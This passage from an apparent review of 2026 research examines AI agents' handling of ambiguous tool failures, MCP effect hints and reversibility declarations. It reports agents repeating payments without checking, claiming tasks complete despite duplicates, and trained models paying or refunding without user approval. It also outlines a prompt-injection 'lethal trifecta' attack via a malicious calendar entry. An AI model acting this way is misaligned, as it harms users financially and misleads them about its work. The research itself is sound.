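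Access to a listing can increase duplicate writes. The strongest models duplicated 28 to 31 percent of the non-idempotent writes they could look up, but only 13 percent of those they could not. When they could not look up a write, they usually asked the operator, who always knew the answer in this simulation. GPT-6 Sol also asked the operator less often when the surrounding software sent a message that it would check before any identical repeat, and the model's duplicates from late requests rose from 50 to 71 percent.

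In 90 percent of the 1,279 runs with a duplicate in the main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed, so users would rarely have found out about the duplicate. Some of these agents had no way of knowing about it, because the network had delivered their request twice. Agents also weren't clearly more careful with actions that can't be undone. After an ambiguous fault, they repeated an email or comment without checking in 9.6 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for reversible actions, but this difference could be due to chance.

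### Paying Alex twice

In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Roy Dipta (2026) added four kinds of problems to AppWorld, a set of nine simulated apps. In the "fault" condition, the agent's first attempt at a required write returns a server error, with the same message whether or not the write went through.

In one task, Claude Sonnet 5 had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers. The payment to the first, Alex, went through but returned the error. In one attempt, the agent looked up its payments, found the $200 payment to Alex and moved on to the others. In another attempt, it paid Alex again without checking. The second payment emptied the user's balance, so the agent charged the last coworker's payment to the user's card. AppWorld's own test passed both attempts because it checked who received money and that each payment was $200, but not how many payments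 each person got.

With the error, the average model failed 21.8 percent of the tasks it had passed without it. The pass rates of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 barely changed, while DeepSeek V3.2's fell from 58.6 to 38.3 percent. Agents mishandled the error, usually by repeating the write without checking, in 12 percent of runs for the two best models and up to 77.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. Since all the models had the same information, much of this variation comes from how habitually they check.

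Mishandling the error often did no harm. Only 41.3 percent of the mishandled runs led to a second effect. In 51.2 percent, the app protected the user from the agent's mistake by refusing the repeated call.

Lia and Roy Dipta conclude that reading the state back before deciding whether to retry is the only policy that is right whether or not the write went through. That is true in their test, where a write has either gone through by the time the error arrives or never will, but reading the state back would not have stopped Claude Opus 5.5 from posting twice on LinkedIn.

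Software can check the outcome of a call for agents that don't do so themselves. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* tested a wrapper that looks up the result after an ambiguous failure and repeats the call only if the effect is missing. At the highest fault level, the wrapper reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 72 to 20 percent in one task and from 76 to 20 percent in the other. The comparison exaggerates the wrapper's benefit, because the researchers had told the unprotected agent to repeat failed calls without checking. They also tested only one small model. When Li tried a similar wrapper, it made practically no difference to the three stronger models, which already checked.

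### Changing the interface and nothing else

Wang's benchmark, AFT-Bench, compares pairs of runs that differ only in the tool's interface, with the same model, task, starting state and fault. Three models, Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, produced 2,385 result rows across six workloads. The table shows the average effect of five improvements to the interface, in percentage points.

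| Fault | What the better interface offers | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply gets lost after the action takes effect | Safe repetition | 56.9 fewer duplicate effects | 37.5 to 76.4 |
| A record or a permission changes before the agent acts | Writes that go through only if nothing has changed | 50.0 fewer unsafe commits | 30.6 to 68.1 |
| The tool misreports the outcome | A check of the actual state | 27.8 fewer wrong final claims | 18.1 to 37.5 |
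| A brief interruption | A way to resume the call | 100 more recoveries | 100 to 100 |
| The program loses its memory of the call | A stored record of the call | 100 more recoveries | 100 to 100 |

An unsafe commit is a change the agent should not have made, such as overwriting a record that someone else had just edited. The wrong final claims include false reports of both failure and success. The two recovery results are less impressive than they look, because an agent cannot resume a call after losing its only means of doing so.

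The models differed most in how much they gained from checking the actual state, which reduced wrong final claims by 47.9 points for DeepSeek, 35.4 for Qwen and 0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol already avoided these errors by reporting cautiously, and it also gained less than the others from safe repetition. A careful model can therefore make up for some of what an interface lacks, but no model could make up for a lack of recovery mechanisms. All three gained the full 100 points from them.

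Wang repeated the two safety tests on a persistent SQLite database. The weaker interfaces led to nine duplicates and three unsafe commits, while the better ones led to none.

These results show that the interface matters a great deal when something goes wrong, but they don't show how much a better description would help, because the better interfaces do more than inform the agent. For example, a server that refuses an outdated write prevents the damage even if the agent has read nothing. Of the five improvements, only the check of the actual state works mainly by giving the agent information, and its benefit varied the most between models.

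### Eight ways for the effects to go wrong

Duplicates are only one possible result of an uncertain call. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, list eight "anomalies", patterns in which a task's lasting effects don't match how it ended. For each anomaly, they derive what a tool must provide for software to rule it out.

| Anomaly | What goes wrong | What the tool would have to offer |
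|---|---|---|
| Duplicated | One intended action takes effect twice | Recognition of repeated requests |
| Missing | The task ends as complete without a required effect | A reliable answer about what happened |
| Orphaned | The agent reverses an action without knowing whether it happened | The same answer, before the reversal |
| Residue | An abandoned task leaves an effect behind | A working reversal, or a way to hold the effect back |
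| Premature | An effect that may not last goes out before the task is settled | A preview, or a temporary hold |
| Contaminated | A lasting effect depends on one that the agent later withdraws | A way to trace which effects depend on which |
| Conflicting | Two independent agents change the same thing in incompatible ways | Coordination of access |
| Phantom | The agent withdraws an effect, but an outsider's reaction to it remains | Control over who sees the effect, and when |

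The top three all begin with the lost confirmation and differ in what the agent does next. In the duplicated case, the agent assumes the payment failed and sends it again. Both payments go through, so the supplier receives $1,000 in total.

In the missing case, the original request never reached the bank, but the agent assumes that it did and marks the order as complete. The supplier has not been paid, and no error remains to show it. The catalog leaves out planning mistakes, such as an agent forgetting to pay.

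In the orphaned case, the agent decides to cancel the order and requests a refund as a precaution. If the payment never went through, the refund returns money that nobody paid. Trofimov and Novikov count the refund as an anomaly even if the payment did go through, because the agent was only guessing that it had. A refund tool that first looks up the payment, and does nothing if there was none, removes the problem even if the agent never learns whether the payment went through.

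The other five can occur even when every reply arrives. In one example, an agent has €1,500 for a trip and books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the user has paid €900 for a trip that isn't happening, which is an example of residue. A price quote before booking would have prevented this, and so would a description that mentioned the refund rule, if the agent had taken it into account.

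### Limits that better software cannot remove

If a tool offers none of this, the agent can only call it and read the reply. Trofimov and Novikov identify four limits on what any software around the agent can guarantee in that case.

The most general case is a call that times out, leaving the agent unsure whether it took effect. The agent can repeat the call and risk a duplicate, carry on and risk a missing effect, or reverse the call and risk refunding a payment that never went through. If it gives up without reversing anything, it may leave partial changes behind. If it waits, the task stays unfinished. To avoid these risks, it needs a lasting acknowledgment, a status check that gives a definite answer, or a call that is safe to repeat and returns the original result.

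If two agents make incompatible changes and neither change can be undone, no general method can repair the result afterward, so something has to control the order of the changes before they happen.

Reversing a call also doesn't undo what other people have already done in response. If a supplier starts manufacturing after receiving an offer, withdrawing the offer doesn't stop production. The only general protection is to delay sending the offer until it is final.

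The last limit applies to tasks that need several irreversible actions through different tools, such as buying a non-refundable flight and a non-refundable concert ticket. A crash between the two purchases leaves the user with only one of them, and the agent may be unable to buy the other or undo the first. To ensure that either both purchases go through or neither does, both sellers would have to support a preparatory step in which each promises to complete its sale before either sale is final.

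Trofimov and Novikov present these limits as consequences of their definitions and leave formal proofs for later, though Li's result on late requests proves part of the limit on unknown outcomes. These limits mean that a longer description helps only when the tool has something to describe. If the bank accepts keys and the description doesn't mention them, adding one sentence can prevent a double payment. If the bank has neither keys nor a status check, the description can only warn the agent to ask someone before repeating the call.

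MCP has little standard vocabulary for any of this. According to Trofimov and Novikov, its effect hints don't fully express any of the eight capabilities. The idempotent hint comes closest, but it only marks a tool as safe to repeat and doesn't provide a key that would make repeating it safe. An MCP extension also gives a long-running call a handle that the agent can use to check the call's status later. But the handle, like a confirmation, can get lost on its way to the agent.

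An agent also learns little from a failed call about whether to try again. Mehan (2026), in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, found that the July 2026 version of the protocol has no standard field in a failed tool result to show whether repeating the call is safe. Mehan also provoked 21 failures on ten public servers, and none of the replies included that information, even in prose. This test is weaker evidence than the missing field, because nearly all the failures came from nonexistent tools or bad arguments, where a repeat would probably do no harm. Mehan avoided causing timeouts and half-finished actions on other people's servers, so the sample leaves out the failures for which this information matters most.

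## Effect hints in the Model Context Protocol and whether models use them

A tool's author can use MCP's four effect hints (read-only, destructive, idempotent and open-world) to supply in advance some of the information that a failed call leaves out. The hints have been part of the protocol since March 2025. An author can add them in a minute, so they would be the quickest remedy for a thin description if agents, or the software around them, acted on the hints.

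### Defaults that assume the worst

Each hint can be true, false or absent, and MCP defines what an absent one means. A March 2026 post on Model Context Protocol's official blog gives an example of what a client might do with each hint. ("Client" here means the whole application that runs the agent, as it usually does in discussions of the hints.)

| Hint | Value when absent | What a client may do when it is true |
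|---|---|---|
| Read-only | False | Skip the confirmation dialog |
| Destructive | True | Show a warning before the call |
| Idempotent | False | Repeat the call after a failure |
| Open-world | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

A client that follows the defaults treats a tool with no hints as the most dangerous kind, one that changes its environment, may destroy something, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with the outside world.

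The hints also depend on each other. The destructive hint has a meaning only when the tool is not read-only, as docs.rs' *Struct ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for a Rust library, points out. The same goes for the idempotent hint, since repeating a call that changes nothing is harmless. A client can therefore check the hints in sequence. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026) gives such a sequence in an article on Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent:

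1. If the tool is read-only, the risk is low and the client may approve the call automatically.
2. If not, and the tool is destructive, the client always asks the user.
3. If it is neither, but open-world, the client flags the outside access and asks the user.
4. Otherwise the client applies whatever approval policy the user has set.

Suppose a client applies these steps to `set_power`, the invented tool that switches both the lamp and the heater. With no hints, step 2 applies, and the client asks before switching on either device. But an honest author who is thinking of lamps might mark the tool as neither destructive nor open-world. Those hints make the heater less safe, because the client then reaches step 4 and, depending on the user's settings, may switch it on without asking.

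Unlike the other hints, the open-world hint matters after the call as well as before it. A web page or email that a tool fetches may contain instructions from an attacker, and a model can't reliably distinguish them from the user's. The open world could mean anything beyond the company network or anything beyond the user's own machine, depending on where the server runs.

### Whether an untrusted hint is worth having

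The Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to treat the hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The reference page for programmers is stricter and forbids basing any decision about using a tool on hints from an untrusted server. These rules exist because nothing checks the hints, so a malicious server can label a tool read-only and then delete the user's files.

This rule came out of a disagreement among the people reviewing the original proposal. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered what a client would do with a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all such information from untrusted servers, even a tool's display title. The compromise was to call every label a hint, require distrust by default and let each client decide how much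 weight to give the hints.

The cautious defaults make Spahr-Summers's question harder to answer. A hint adds information only when it differs from its default, and every such difference is a reason for less caution, because it marks the tool as read-only, not destructive, safe to repeat, or closed to the outside. A client that follows the defaults strictly already treats an unlabeled tool as destructive, so a "destructive" label from an untrusted server adds nothing, and a "read-only" label from that server can't be relied on. Hosmer therefore seems to be right about strict clients. But some clients follow the defaults less strictly, and they may show a warning for a tool explicitly labeled "destructive" that they would not have shown for an unlabeled one.

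Hints are more useful within one organization. A company that runs its own servers has reason to believe their labels and can write rules around them, for example that no destructive tool runs without approval. Most clients don't yet distinguish these servers from others, and trust any server the user has installed. Even labels written in good faith can be wrong. Four annotators who labeled BFCL's functions disagreed about 11 of the 49 that change anything.

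The blog post suggests judging any new label by whether it is a hint, which informs a decision, or a contract, which enforces one. A label that is valuable only when it is true belongs in a part of the system that can make it true. For instance, being certain that a tool can't send data out requires blocking its network access. The read-only hint fits this test awkwardly because its main use is to let a client skip a confirmation, which is safe only if the label is true. Using it is still reasonable with a trusted server that makes occasional mistakes, as long as something else, such as a backup, limits the damage.

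A label on one tool can't describe what several tools can do together. A tool that searches email is harmless or dangerous depending on the other tools in the session. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, see untrusted content and send messages to outsiders. An attacker who controls some of the content can then make the agent send out the private data. Researchers demonstrated this with a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool that runs code.

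### Proposed additions and the July 2026 revision

According to the blog, five proposals for new hints or closely related features were open in March 2026. They included labels for secrets and unsafe output, and a scheme for marking trust and sensitivity that GitHub and OpenAI staff wrote after running into gaps in production. An interest group formed to consider such proposals together. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April 20, names one facilitator each from GitHub and OpenAI, and other members from GitHub, Microsoft, Cloudflare and Nordstrom. The group can recommend changes to the protocol but can't make them.

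The charter lists four draft proposals for discussion: the trust and sensitivity labels, a comprehensive set of new labels, model preferences for tools, and checks that run before a call. It lists the group's meeting frequency as "TBD".

As of the July 2026 revision, the protocol included none of this. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists that revision's changes, including the removal of sessions and a request that servers list their tools in a consistent order, none of which concerns the hints. The hints are still optional, and the rule about trusted servers still applies.

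One of the group's open questions is whether to allow hints that change from one call to the next. Then `set_power` could be non-destructive for `dev_17` and destructive for `dev_18`, but someone would still have to tell the server which device is the heater.

The slow pace is partly deliberate. When an early version of the comprehensive set appeared, the maintainer Jonathan Hefner objected that it wasn't clear what a client would do differently with the new labels, and the blog now recommends asking this about every proposal. Developers can try out new labels in a separate metadata field, but ordinary clients won't read them. Users also want different things. Developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as friction and prefer to confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little harm, while companies that adopt MCP want more labels.

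### How many tools carry hints

Even MCP's own demonstration server, Everything, had hints on only one of its 18 tools until the maintainers accepted a change in May. The change, which olaservo (2026) proposed in January, is *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*.

Two studies looked more broadly at servers in the official MCP registry. Trofimov and Novikov copied the whole registry on July 27, 2026, and asked all 9,234 servers with a network address for their lists of tools. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from 7,258 that users install and run on their own computers. Afsar tried to start each one once, and 195 started. The table shows the share of tools with hints in each study.

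| | Hosted servers | Hosted servers, without the largest publisher | Locally run servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 98,291 | 54,064 | 2,766 |
| No hints | 26.0% | 47.2% | 58.8% |
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% | 41.2% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% | – |
| A destructive hint that applies | 12.9% | 11.7% | – |
| Labeled destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% | – |

Most of the difference between the two studies' "no hints" figures comes from one publisher, which runs 1,274 of the 4,838 hosted servers and supplies 45 percent of the tools. All of its tools carry all four hints, mostly in the same combination. Without that publisher, the gap falls from 33 percentage points to about 12.

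The remaining gap may reflect a real difference between hosted and locally run servers, but it could also be chance. Every server in Afsar's sample put hints on all of its tools (72 servers) or on none (122), so the sample is closer to 194 independent observations than to 2,766. One server had 300 of the tools, so its author's choice alone could have moved the result by about 11 percentage points. Afsar also measured 24 well-known servers. Sixteen started, and 41.5 percent of their tools had no hints. Studies of popular servers may therefore overestimate how common hints are.

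A destructive hint applies to 12.9 percent of the hosted tools. About two thirds have a value for this hint, but most of those are also marked read-only, which makes the value meaningless. Since read-only tools don't need the hint, a better measure is the share that have it among tools not marked read-only. Based on the published percentages, that share is between 27 and 33 percent, or between 16 and 20 percent without the largest publisher. Many of the unlabeled tools are presumably read-only in fact, so even this share understates how well authors label the tools that need the hint.

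Neither study checked whether the hints were correct. Trofimov and Novikov called none of the tools, and Afsar called none that had side effects. A hint's presence is also weak evidence that someone thought about it, since the most common combination of hints on hosted servers largely comes from one publisher's template.

### Hints in the function description

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) write in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* that the hints often never reach the model, as was the case with the first models they trained. Their later benchmark, CAREFUL-Bench, tested what happens when the hints do reach the model.

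Kovalenko and Redchych had already run BFCL's 128 functions to determine their effects. They then added the corresponding read-only, destructive and idempotent hints to each function's description, without changing anything else or telling the models to use the hints. Claude Haiku 5.5 and seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters attempted the same 800 conversations with and without the hints.

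The hints made no measurable difference to any model's success. The largest change was in Hammer2.1-7B, which succeeded in 38 conversations it had failed without the hints and failed 23 it had completed without them, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.07). The other seven models' success rates changed by less than one percentage point. Repeating a run can change more than that. Between 22 and 147 of the 800 results differed between runs of the same open model under conditions that made no difference overall.

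Destructive calls that nobody had requested, where the hints should have had their clearest effect, fell in three models and rose in the other five. The largest drop was eight calls, in Haiku (from 201 to 193), while Falcon3-7B's count rose from 366 to 464. The paper gives no significance test for these counts, and they vary a good deal. Haiku's count fell from 67 to 40 in the long conversations but rose from 24 to 37 in the basic ones. Haiku also asked questions in slightly more turns (160 instead of 143), but questions in this benchmark are rarely requests for permission.

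The three yes-or-no labels mostly repeat what is already clear from a good function name, so these results don't show that models ignore information about effects in general. The same redundancy may explain why Li's warning about non-idempotent writes did not reduce duplicates. Labels might matter more for functions with misleading names or hidden effects, but BFCL has few of these.

The models were also small or inexpensive. The newest agents in the Sophia Silva test sometimes followed a tool description that earlier ones ignored, so leading models may respond to hints that these eight did not. Kovalenko and Redchych also did not test an instruction such as "ask before calling any tool marked destructive", which might change the result.

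### Four effects and a footprint

In their earlier paper, Kovalenko and Redchych tried to teach a model to act according to what its tools do. They built EffectWorld, a simulated office with 18 tools for contacts, a calendar, email and a task list. Each tool has one of four effect types, and each type has a rule for how the model should behave.

| Effect | Meaning | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
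| Pure | Computes an answer from its arguments alone | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Don't call it if the answer is already known |
| Read | Looks at data without changing it | List emails | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that the agent can correct later | Move a meeting | First read what it will change |
| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Send an email | Propose it and wait for the user's approval |

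The boundary between the last two depends on the consequences. Sending an email is destructive because people have read it, even though it only adds a message to the mailbox.

Each tool also declares whether it is idempotent and lists the resources it reads and writes, which are called its *footprint*. The entries are patterns that the call's arguments fill in. For example, `update_event` reads and writes `event:{event_id}`, so a call that moves event 42 touches only `event:42`. `find_events` reads `event:*`, meaning every event. A program can use these footprints to work out that moving event 42 does not affect event 7, or that an agent changed an event without reading it first. MCP's hints don't allow this because they are the same for every call to a tool. A footprint could also distinguish a call to the heater from a call to the lamp, though it would include the curtain only if somebody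 had listed curtains as a resource.

With these declarations, a program can replay an agent's calls and check whether they were safe, without a human or a second model. The calls pass if the user approved every destructive one, the agent never repeated a non-idempotent write, and the agent read each item before changing it.

### What training taught the model

The main experiments used Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Kovalenko and Redchych trained it on 5,976 correct solutions to office tasks and about 15,000 examples from public collections of tool use. The system prompt stated the main rules, such as confirming before any irreversible action, but the model was not given the tools' declared effects. They then tested the model on similar office tasks, harder office tasks, and tasks in an online shop whose 17 tools were new to it.

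| | Before training | After training | After training with effects shown and some tools renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar office tasks | 52.6% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Harder office tasks | 51.7% | 81.5% | 81.2% |
| Shop tasks | 74.4% | 82.6% | 83.9% |
| Unapproved destructive calls in the shop | 7 | 24 | 19 |

(The percentages are for a mode in which the model may make several linked calls in one turn. The bottom row covers 547 tasks.)

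In the office, the training worked almost perfectly. The untrained model made 94 destructive calls without approval in 498 tasks, and the first trained version made none.

In the shop, the trained model completed more tasks with fewer calls, but it paid, cancelled or refunded without approval 24 times, compared with 7 for the untrained model. The results were worst for purchases, where the untrained model handled 75 percent correctly and the first two trained versions handled between 21 and 39 percent. Each trained version paid without asking in 13 to 19 of the 28 purchase tasks, and if the user then objected to the wording of its answer, it paid again.

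Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the model had learned to ask for confirmation based on the names of the office tools. Its training showed that a good agent asks before deleting an event or sending an email, but never showed that these two tools shared an effect type. The model therefore had no basis for treating "place order" as another tool of that type.

They tested this by training another version with each tool's effect type, and whether it was idempotent, included in its description. In a third of the office examples, the tools also had different names, so that the model couldn't rely on the names. In the shop, unapproved destructive calls fell from 24 to 19, which could be chance, and the share of purchases made after a confirmation rose from 32 to 50 percent. Showing the effects may have helped a little, but this version was still less cautious than even the untrained model.

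The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate names as the cause. The shop differs in names, arguments and subject, and the habit could depend on any of the three. The version with visible effects also changed two things at once. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest renaming every tool in every example, or adding a third kind of workplace to the training, to test whether the model can learn to confirm based on a tool's effects.

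Other results indicate that the habit is fragile. Unapproved destructive calls in the shop rose to 64 when 1,500 public examples were replaced with ones in which the model declines a request because no available tool fits it. A version trained to prefer good actions over bad ones made 5 such calls, but it completed 67.1 percent of the shop tasks, compared with 83.7 percent for a version that had the same extra training without the bad examples.

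Three other small models showed the same pattern, with 1, 2 and 2 unapproved destructive calls in the shop before training and 45, 6 and 39 afterward. They are weaker evidence than Qwen3-4B, because their untrained versions completed only 8 to 14 percent of the shop tasks and presumably seldom got as far as paying. Qwen3-4B could already do most of the shop tasks before training and usually asked before spending money. Training on one narrow set of tools appears to have overwritten a more general caution. None of the models had more than 4 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to large models trained on many kinds of tools.

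### Hints for the client and not the model

Defenders of the hints can reply that MCP's designers intended them for the client, which decides whether to ask the user before it passes on a call. The blog calls this the most common use. If a user asks an agent to clean up old files and the agent calls `delete_file`, the client detects the destructive label and shows a dialog with the files before anything is deleted. This works whether or not the model read the label or would have acted on it. Ordinary software follows such a rule every time, with any model, so the results from CAREFUL-Bench and EffectWorld don't count against using hints this way.

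This is a good reply for the read-only and destructive hints, and a reason not to wait for models to become more careful. It is less convincing for the idempotent hint. Unless the client handles retries itself, the agent usually decides whether to call again after an ambiguous failure, and it can't use a label that only the client sees. A client could also use the labels before the agent plans, for example by offering it only read-only tools. GitHub's server has a similar read-only mode, which about 17 percent of its users turn on.

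The approval step also depends on tools having hints, and nearly half of the tools on hosted servers other than the largest publisher's have none. A client that follows the cautious defaults has to ask for approval before using any of these tools, even read-only ones, and users who see that many dialogs will probably stop reading them. If a client ignores the defaults, it will let some destructive calls through. Even perfect hints would not help much with a shell or `execute_sql`, because the risk depends on the command.

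The approval dialog may also contain little information. As of March 2026, no client displayed the hints in its approval prompts, according to the blog. The specification recommends showing the user the tool's inputs, so for the heater the user would see a request to approve `set_power` with `dev_18` and `true`. A hint can trigger this prompt, but the user answering it knows no more about the heater than the agent did.

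## Proposals for fuller effect declarations

An *effect declaration* is a structured statement of what a tool reads, changes and requires, and how to undo its effect. MCP's four hints are a minimal version. Several groups proposed much fuller versions in 2026. Most of these are for software to read rather than the model, so they can work even if the model ignores hints.

### Planners, compilers and the semantic web

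Planning programs have used declarations like these for more than 50 years. *Contract2Tool* (Suresh Babu and Iyer, 2026) recounts that STRIPS, a planning system from 1971, represents each action by the conditions it requires and the effects it produces, and that a language called PDDL later standardized the notation. An entry for the heater might have "the grille is clear" as a precondition and "the heater is on" as an effect. With enough entries, a program can search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal or returns to an earlier state. According to *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), an action is reversible in STRIPS planning if some further sequence of actions restores the state from before it.

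Kovalenko and Redchych borrowed the idea for the footprints in EffectWorld from type-and-effect systems, which Lucassen and Gifford described in 1988. These systems label each piece of a program with the parts of memory it reads and writes, so that a compiler can work out which pieces it can safely reorder.

The closest ancestor of these proposals is the semantic web service. In the early 2000s, researchers wanted software agents to find and combine online services without human help. OWL-S, a format from 2004, described a service by its inputs, outputs, preconditions and effects. According to *Contemporary Semantic Web Service Frameworks* (2012), the preconditions and effects represented the change the service makes in the real world. A rival format, WSMO, described the same four things. Work on both stopped around 2008.

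Polleres, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Historic Roots of Agentic AI in Semantic Web Services*, attribute the low adoption partly to the effort of writing formal descriptions. Few services had one, so the registries and engines that depended on them remained prototypes. Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025), in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, add that people struggled to agree on shared vocabularies, and that the agents of the time reasoned too poorly for their results to justify the work. Services also differed too much from one another. Verborgh, in *Fostering intelligence by enabling it*, complained that 12,000 web interfaces meant 12,000 ways for a machine to use them.

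Language models remove much of the difficulty of declaring effects. They can read ordinary text and cope with unfamiliar interfaces, so people don't have to agree on a formal vocabulary first. They can also draft the declarations, which makes writing them less work. And because agents are now widely used, someone who writes a declaration can expect software to use it.

But a model can't supply a fact that nobody wrote down. Polleres and colleagues also note that natural-language descriptions are ambiguous and that a model's choice between similar tools is hard to inspect. *Unrethinking the Semantic Web*, by Hogan, Lassila and Hendler, takes a similar view. Lassila and Hendler co-wrote the 2001 article that popularized the semantic web, and they now consider it too optimistic to build agents purely from formal knowledge. They also consider it too optimistic to trust purely neural agents with,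 say, healthcare decisions, and they expect a mixture to work best. Most of the 2026 proposals are such mixtures, in which a language model picks the action and fixed rules check it against a declaration.

### Five classes of reversibility

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose a vocabulary called Reversibility Classes. A tool's class depends on what it would take to recover from a call that succeeded as requested.

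| Class | Name | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changed | Act freely |
| R1 | Restorable | Putting back exactly the earlier state | Act, then notify the user |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action with an acceptable result and a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
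| R3 | Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort (includes changes to access, credentials, availability or physical state) | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | Nothing can recall the result or make up for it | Never act without explicit authorization |

R1 is harder to meet than it looks, because exact restoration has three requirements:

1. A complete record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy saved before the call.
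2. Whoever makes the call can write that state back without another person's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log, for example, may record the earlier state completely and still give the agent no way to restore it.

Each tool has a base class that covers the broadest effect it can have. Rules can assign a different class to particular arguments. The software checks the rules in order and applies the first that matches. If an argument is missing or no rule matches, the base class applies. A tool with no record counts as R4, unless it comes from a trusted server whose MCP hints suggest a class.

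Such rules would let `set_power` have different classes for the lamp and the heater, which MCP's hints can't do. Physical changes fall under R3, so the tool would presumably start in R3, and a household could record an exception for the lamp.

### A file edit, a message and a query

An edit to a private file can count as R1 if the software around the agent backs up the file before the call and confirms the backup. If the backup fails, the edit keeps its underlying class. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, that class was R4, and the agent's edit did not go ahead.

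A message to an outsider is R4 even if the sender can delete it afterward, because the recipient still knows what they read. No local exception can lower this class while the message is still a disclosure. This is stricter than MCP's definition of "destructive", under which an email to the wrong person counts only as an addition. The rule is more lenient for notifications sent automatically after another change, because the tool takes the class of that change. Waghmare and Sufi admit that the boundary between disclosures and automatic notifications needs clearer guidance.

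Database queries can fall into several classes. One SQLite server in the registry has separate tools for different kinds of query. `read_query` is R0. `create_table` is R2, because dropping the new table restores the database except for an empty internal table that may remain. `write_query` is R4, because the tool commits the change before it returns, so a later rollback command cannot undo it.

A tool like `execute_sql`, which accepts any query, needs rules that inspect the query's text. Checking that the query begins with SELECT isn't enough, because a SELECT can call a function that changes data. Waghmare and Sufi therefore recommend that a rule lower the class only when the query matches a narrow form known to be safe, not merely because it contains no dangerous keyword.

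### How far the labels can be trusted

Waghmare and Sufi assigned draft classes to 536 tools on 20 MCP servers, with AI assistance. They put 333 in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4.

To compare these with MCP's hints, they converted the hints into classes. Read-only tools became R0, and other open-world tools became R4. The rest became R3 if destructive and R1 if not. Of the 481 tools with comparable hints, 118 (24.5 percent) got a different class from the one in the registry. For 61 of them, the difference would affect whether the software asks for approval. It would ask for 20 of these only under the registry's classes, and for the other 41 only under the hints. The 20 include ten tools that the hints mark as read-only and the registry marks as irreversible.

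In 81 of the 118 cases, the conversion put an open-world tool in R4 and the registry listed it lower. The hints cannot express that a booking is refundable for a fee, so the 118 is not a count of mislabeled tools.

The registry's own labels are also uncertain. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools, rated 148 and agreed with the draft on 75 (50.7 percent). Most of the other ratings were higher. The agreement was very uneven:

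| Draft class | Tools rated | Same class in the review |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

The sample deliberately included all the R1 and R2 tools, which are rare. If each class were weighted by how common it is in the registry, the match would be about 74 percent. Neither figure measures independent agreement, because Sufi co-wrote the paper and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the 148 tools. The AI proposed rating one browser search tool as harmless because it had overlooked an option to write the results to a file.

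Calls that change nothing and calls that nobody can reverse seem fairly easy to recognize. Classifying the calls in between depends on who else might have seen the change and who has permission to reverse it, and a tool's documentation may not make either clear.

The software that assigns the classes passed all 738 checks of its rules, but the expected answers came from those same rules, so the checks show only that the code follows them. Waghmare and Sufi say their evidence does not establish that the labels are right across the registry, that recovery generally works, or that the system reduces harm in real use.

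### Undoing one change and losing another

The most useful part of the study tests whether "undo" really restores things. In one test with a text file, the steps were as follows:

1. The software saves a copy of the file, and the agent edits one paragraph.
2. A colleague edits a different paragraph.
3. The software restores the saved copy to undo the agent's edit.

This removed both the agent's edit and the colleague's in all four versions of the file. A more careful procedure compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, and removed only the agent's edit. When the agent and the colleague had edited the same line, the procedure left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

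The same thing happened in a database. The agent created a table, a colleague added a row to it, and dropping the table deleted the row. The database then matched its original state, so a test that only compared the states before and after would have counted this as a perfect recovery.

With Git, the standard system for tracking versions of code, the documented undo steps back by one saved change. If a colleague had saved a change after the agent's, the command took the colleague's change off the branch and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file was still on disk. The command also failed to restore a merge that had been in progress. The registry's R1 for that tool therefore holds only under a condition that is missing from the label.

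Closing a browser tab had different results in different browsers. Unsaved text in a plain text box came back when Chromium and Firefox reopened the tab, but not in Safari. Text in a rich editor came back in none of them. (The researchers operated Safari differently, so the browser itself may not be the reason.)

These cases show that undoing a change requires that nobody has built on it in the meantime. A declaration that names an undo command should include that condition. The cases are few and hand-picked, so they can't show how often recovery fails.

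### Contracts that select the next tool

Suresh Babu and Iyer use declarations to decide which tools the model gets to see. Their contract for a tool is

```
c = (R, E, ρ, k)
```

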